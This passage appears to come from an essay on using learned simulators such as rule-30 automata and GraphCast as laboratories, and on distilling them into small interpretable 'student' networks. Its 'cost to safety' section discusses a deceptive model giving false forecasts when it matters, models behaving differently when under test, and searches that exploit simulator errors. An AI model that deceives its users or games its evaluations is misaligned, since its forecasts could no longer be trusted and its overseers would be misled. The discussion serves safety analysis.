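The general procedure is ordinary experimental science. Researchers choose starting states, run the model, look for a pattern, and test the pattern on runs they haven't used yet. A simulator has advantages over the real world because researchers can repeat a run with one thing changed, create conditions that would be dangerous or impossible outside a computer, and record everything. Thompson's discovery about the two bishops was a version of this that needed no sampling, since the table covered every position.

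Finding patterns this way means computing every run in full, and rarer exceptions take more runs to detect. If a pattern holds in n random runs without an exception, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 runs without an exception, for example, the pattern could still fail in about one case in 3,300. People don't need such estimates when they can prove the pattern from the rule, as they can in the traffic example.

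The domain may have no pattern to find. Rule 184 is simple, and nobody considers it irreducible. For rule 30, by contrast, experiments would quickly show that half the cells are 1s, but people have looked for much more than that without success. Researchers who test thousands of possible patterns will also find some that hold only by chance.

A pattern found in a learned simulator may come from the network rather than the domain it simulates. The starting conditions that corrected GraphCast's ten-day forecasts helped Pangu-Weather far less, so much of the correction was specific to GraphCast. Comparing independently trained models is a good way to catch such patterns, but networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. Researchers still have to check the pattern in the real world, and a simulator is most useful when it narrows down which checks are worth making.

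Interpretability is still useful. If researchers can show that the network applies one rule in the same way everywhere, they have more reason to trust experiments far from its training data. They can also use an unexplained feature to help decide what to measure in the outputs.

### A student that can't afford to simulate

Networks with more computation sometimes switch from summaries to simulation, so researchers could try to force the opposite change. They would run the simulator to produce many examples, then use those examples to train a second network, the student, that has too little computation to carry out the simulation steps. If the student predicts better than simple guesses do, it must be using some regularity that takes less computation than applying the rule. The researchers would then interpret the student instead of the simulator.

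Rule 54 would be a good first test, because its travelling patterns collide in ways that a network might learn. Simulating 64 steps on 64 cells takes 4,096 operations, so a million examples would take about 4 billion, which is very little for a modern computer. Student networks of different sizes would show how accuracy rises with computation. The smallest one that clearly beats guessing would be the most interesting to study, since it should have the least clutter. Researchers could look in it for a marker of each pattern's position, then edit that marker to see whether the forecast changes accordingly.

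Limiting only the student's depth may not force it to abstract, because a shallow but very wide student could memorise a table for several steps at once, and a student that writes out intermediate rows could still simulate. Asking a coarse question also helps, since a student that has to predict only the number of collisions has less need to track every cell.

The 11 measures of fragment length are a small example from outside automata. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters, while the student, a simple formula, can weigh only 11 numbers, so a person can read all of it. The student could be this small because interpretability had already suggested which inputs to give it. Otherwise, it might have had to choose among every property of millions of fragments. Similarly, in Sadikov and Bratko's stages, a scoring formula for each stage replaces a full table.

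For a computationally intensive simulator such as a climate model, producing the examples may take far more computation than training the student. A student trained on rule 30 might learn nothing, and it would be hard to tell whether no summary exists or the training failed. The summary may also be unreadable, because a student with limited computation can still learn something people find confusing. Othello-GPT, which has too few layers to follow a game move by move, seems to have learned many overlapping local rules. Schut and colleagues' teachability test could screen out some unreadable summaries. If a second network can't learn a summary from examples, a person probably can't either, although success with a network doesn't guarantee success with people.

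### The cost to safety

Researchers who find the saros cycle inside an eclipse model can use it to forecast eclipses and delete the model. But if they find only a loop that applies a rule, they have to keep the model, or an equivalent program, to make forecasts. Microscope AI was supposed to be safer because nobody would deploy the model, and that benefit is partly lost if people have to run the model to get value from it.

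People can check an extracted insight once, at leisure, and test it against other knowledge. If they rely on a running model, every forecast is a new output they have to trust, often in conditions nobody has examined. A deceptive model would have many chances to give a false answer when it mattered. The weights also have to stay available, so somebody could steal them or put them to another use.

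Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. Forecasts can affect markets and elections in this way, but not eclipses or automata. If developers keep training a model on the accuracy of its published forecasts, the training could favour self-fulfilling ones.

Using a simulator as a laboratory can bring back the optimization that microscope AI was meant to avoid. Suppose engineers run a simulator a million times and keep the design with the best score. This procedure is a search, even though the simulator itself does no searching, and it will tend to find designs that exploit the simulator's errors. A person who sees only the winning design may not be able to tell why it won. Testing an idea that people already understand in a simulator is less risky than searching for designs they don't.

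A narrow simulator may be much safer than an agent. The looped network that applies rule 30 doesn't choose actions, and nothing in its task rewards it for affecting the world. Meteorologists have run conventional weather models for decades without worrying that the models had aims of their own. Exact simulators may also be unusually easy to verify. The hand-built network for the Game of Life, for example, has 18 cases to check. Large trained simulators are far less tidy, so verifying them this easily remains a goal.

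The simulator's safety advantage depends on how people build and use it. The domain should be narrow and physical. A model that has to predict people or other AI systems may need to represent their plans, and it is then harder to tell whether the planning is the model's own or theirs. Training should reward accurate predictions of recorded data, not the results of decisions people make with those predictions. The output should have a fixed form that people can compare with measurements, such as a map of temperatures, because free-form advice gives a model far more room to mislead.

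Researchers should also look inside the model for search, and for behaviour that changes when the model seems to be under test. This is a smaller job than extracting everything the model has learned, and it is worth doing even if the model contains no insight. They would have to repeat it after each round of training, because a check on the old weights doesn't cover the new ones.

None of this protects against misuse. A simulator that accurately predicts how a change to a virus affects its spread would be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if it is passive. Access to such a model would need restricting, as would access to the insights in it.

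Commercial pressure works against the condition that people stay between the forecast and the action. A person can read a few forecasts a day, whereas an agent could request thousands and act on them immediately. If a company connects an agent to the simulator, inspecting the simulator reveals little about what the combined system will do, because the agent decides which simulations to run and how to use the results.
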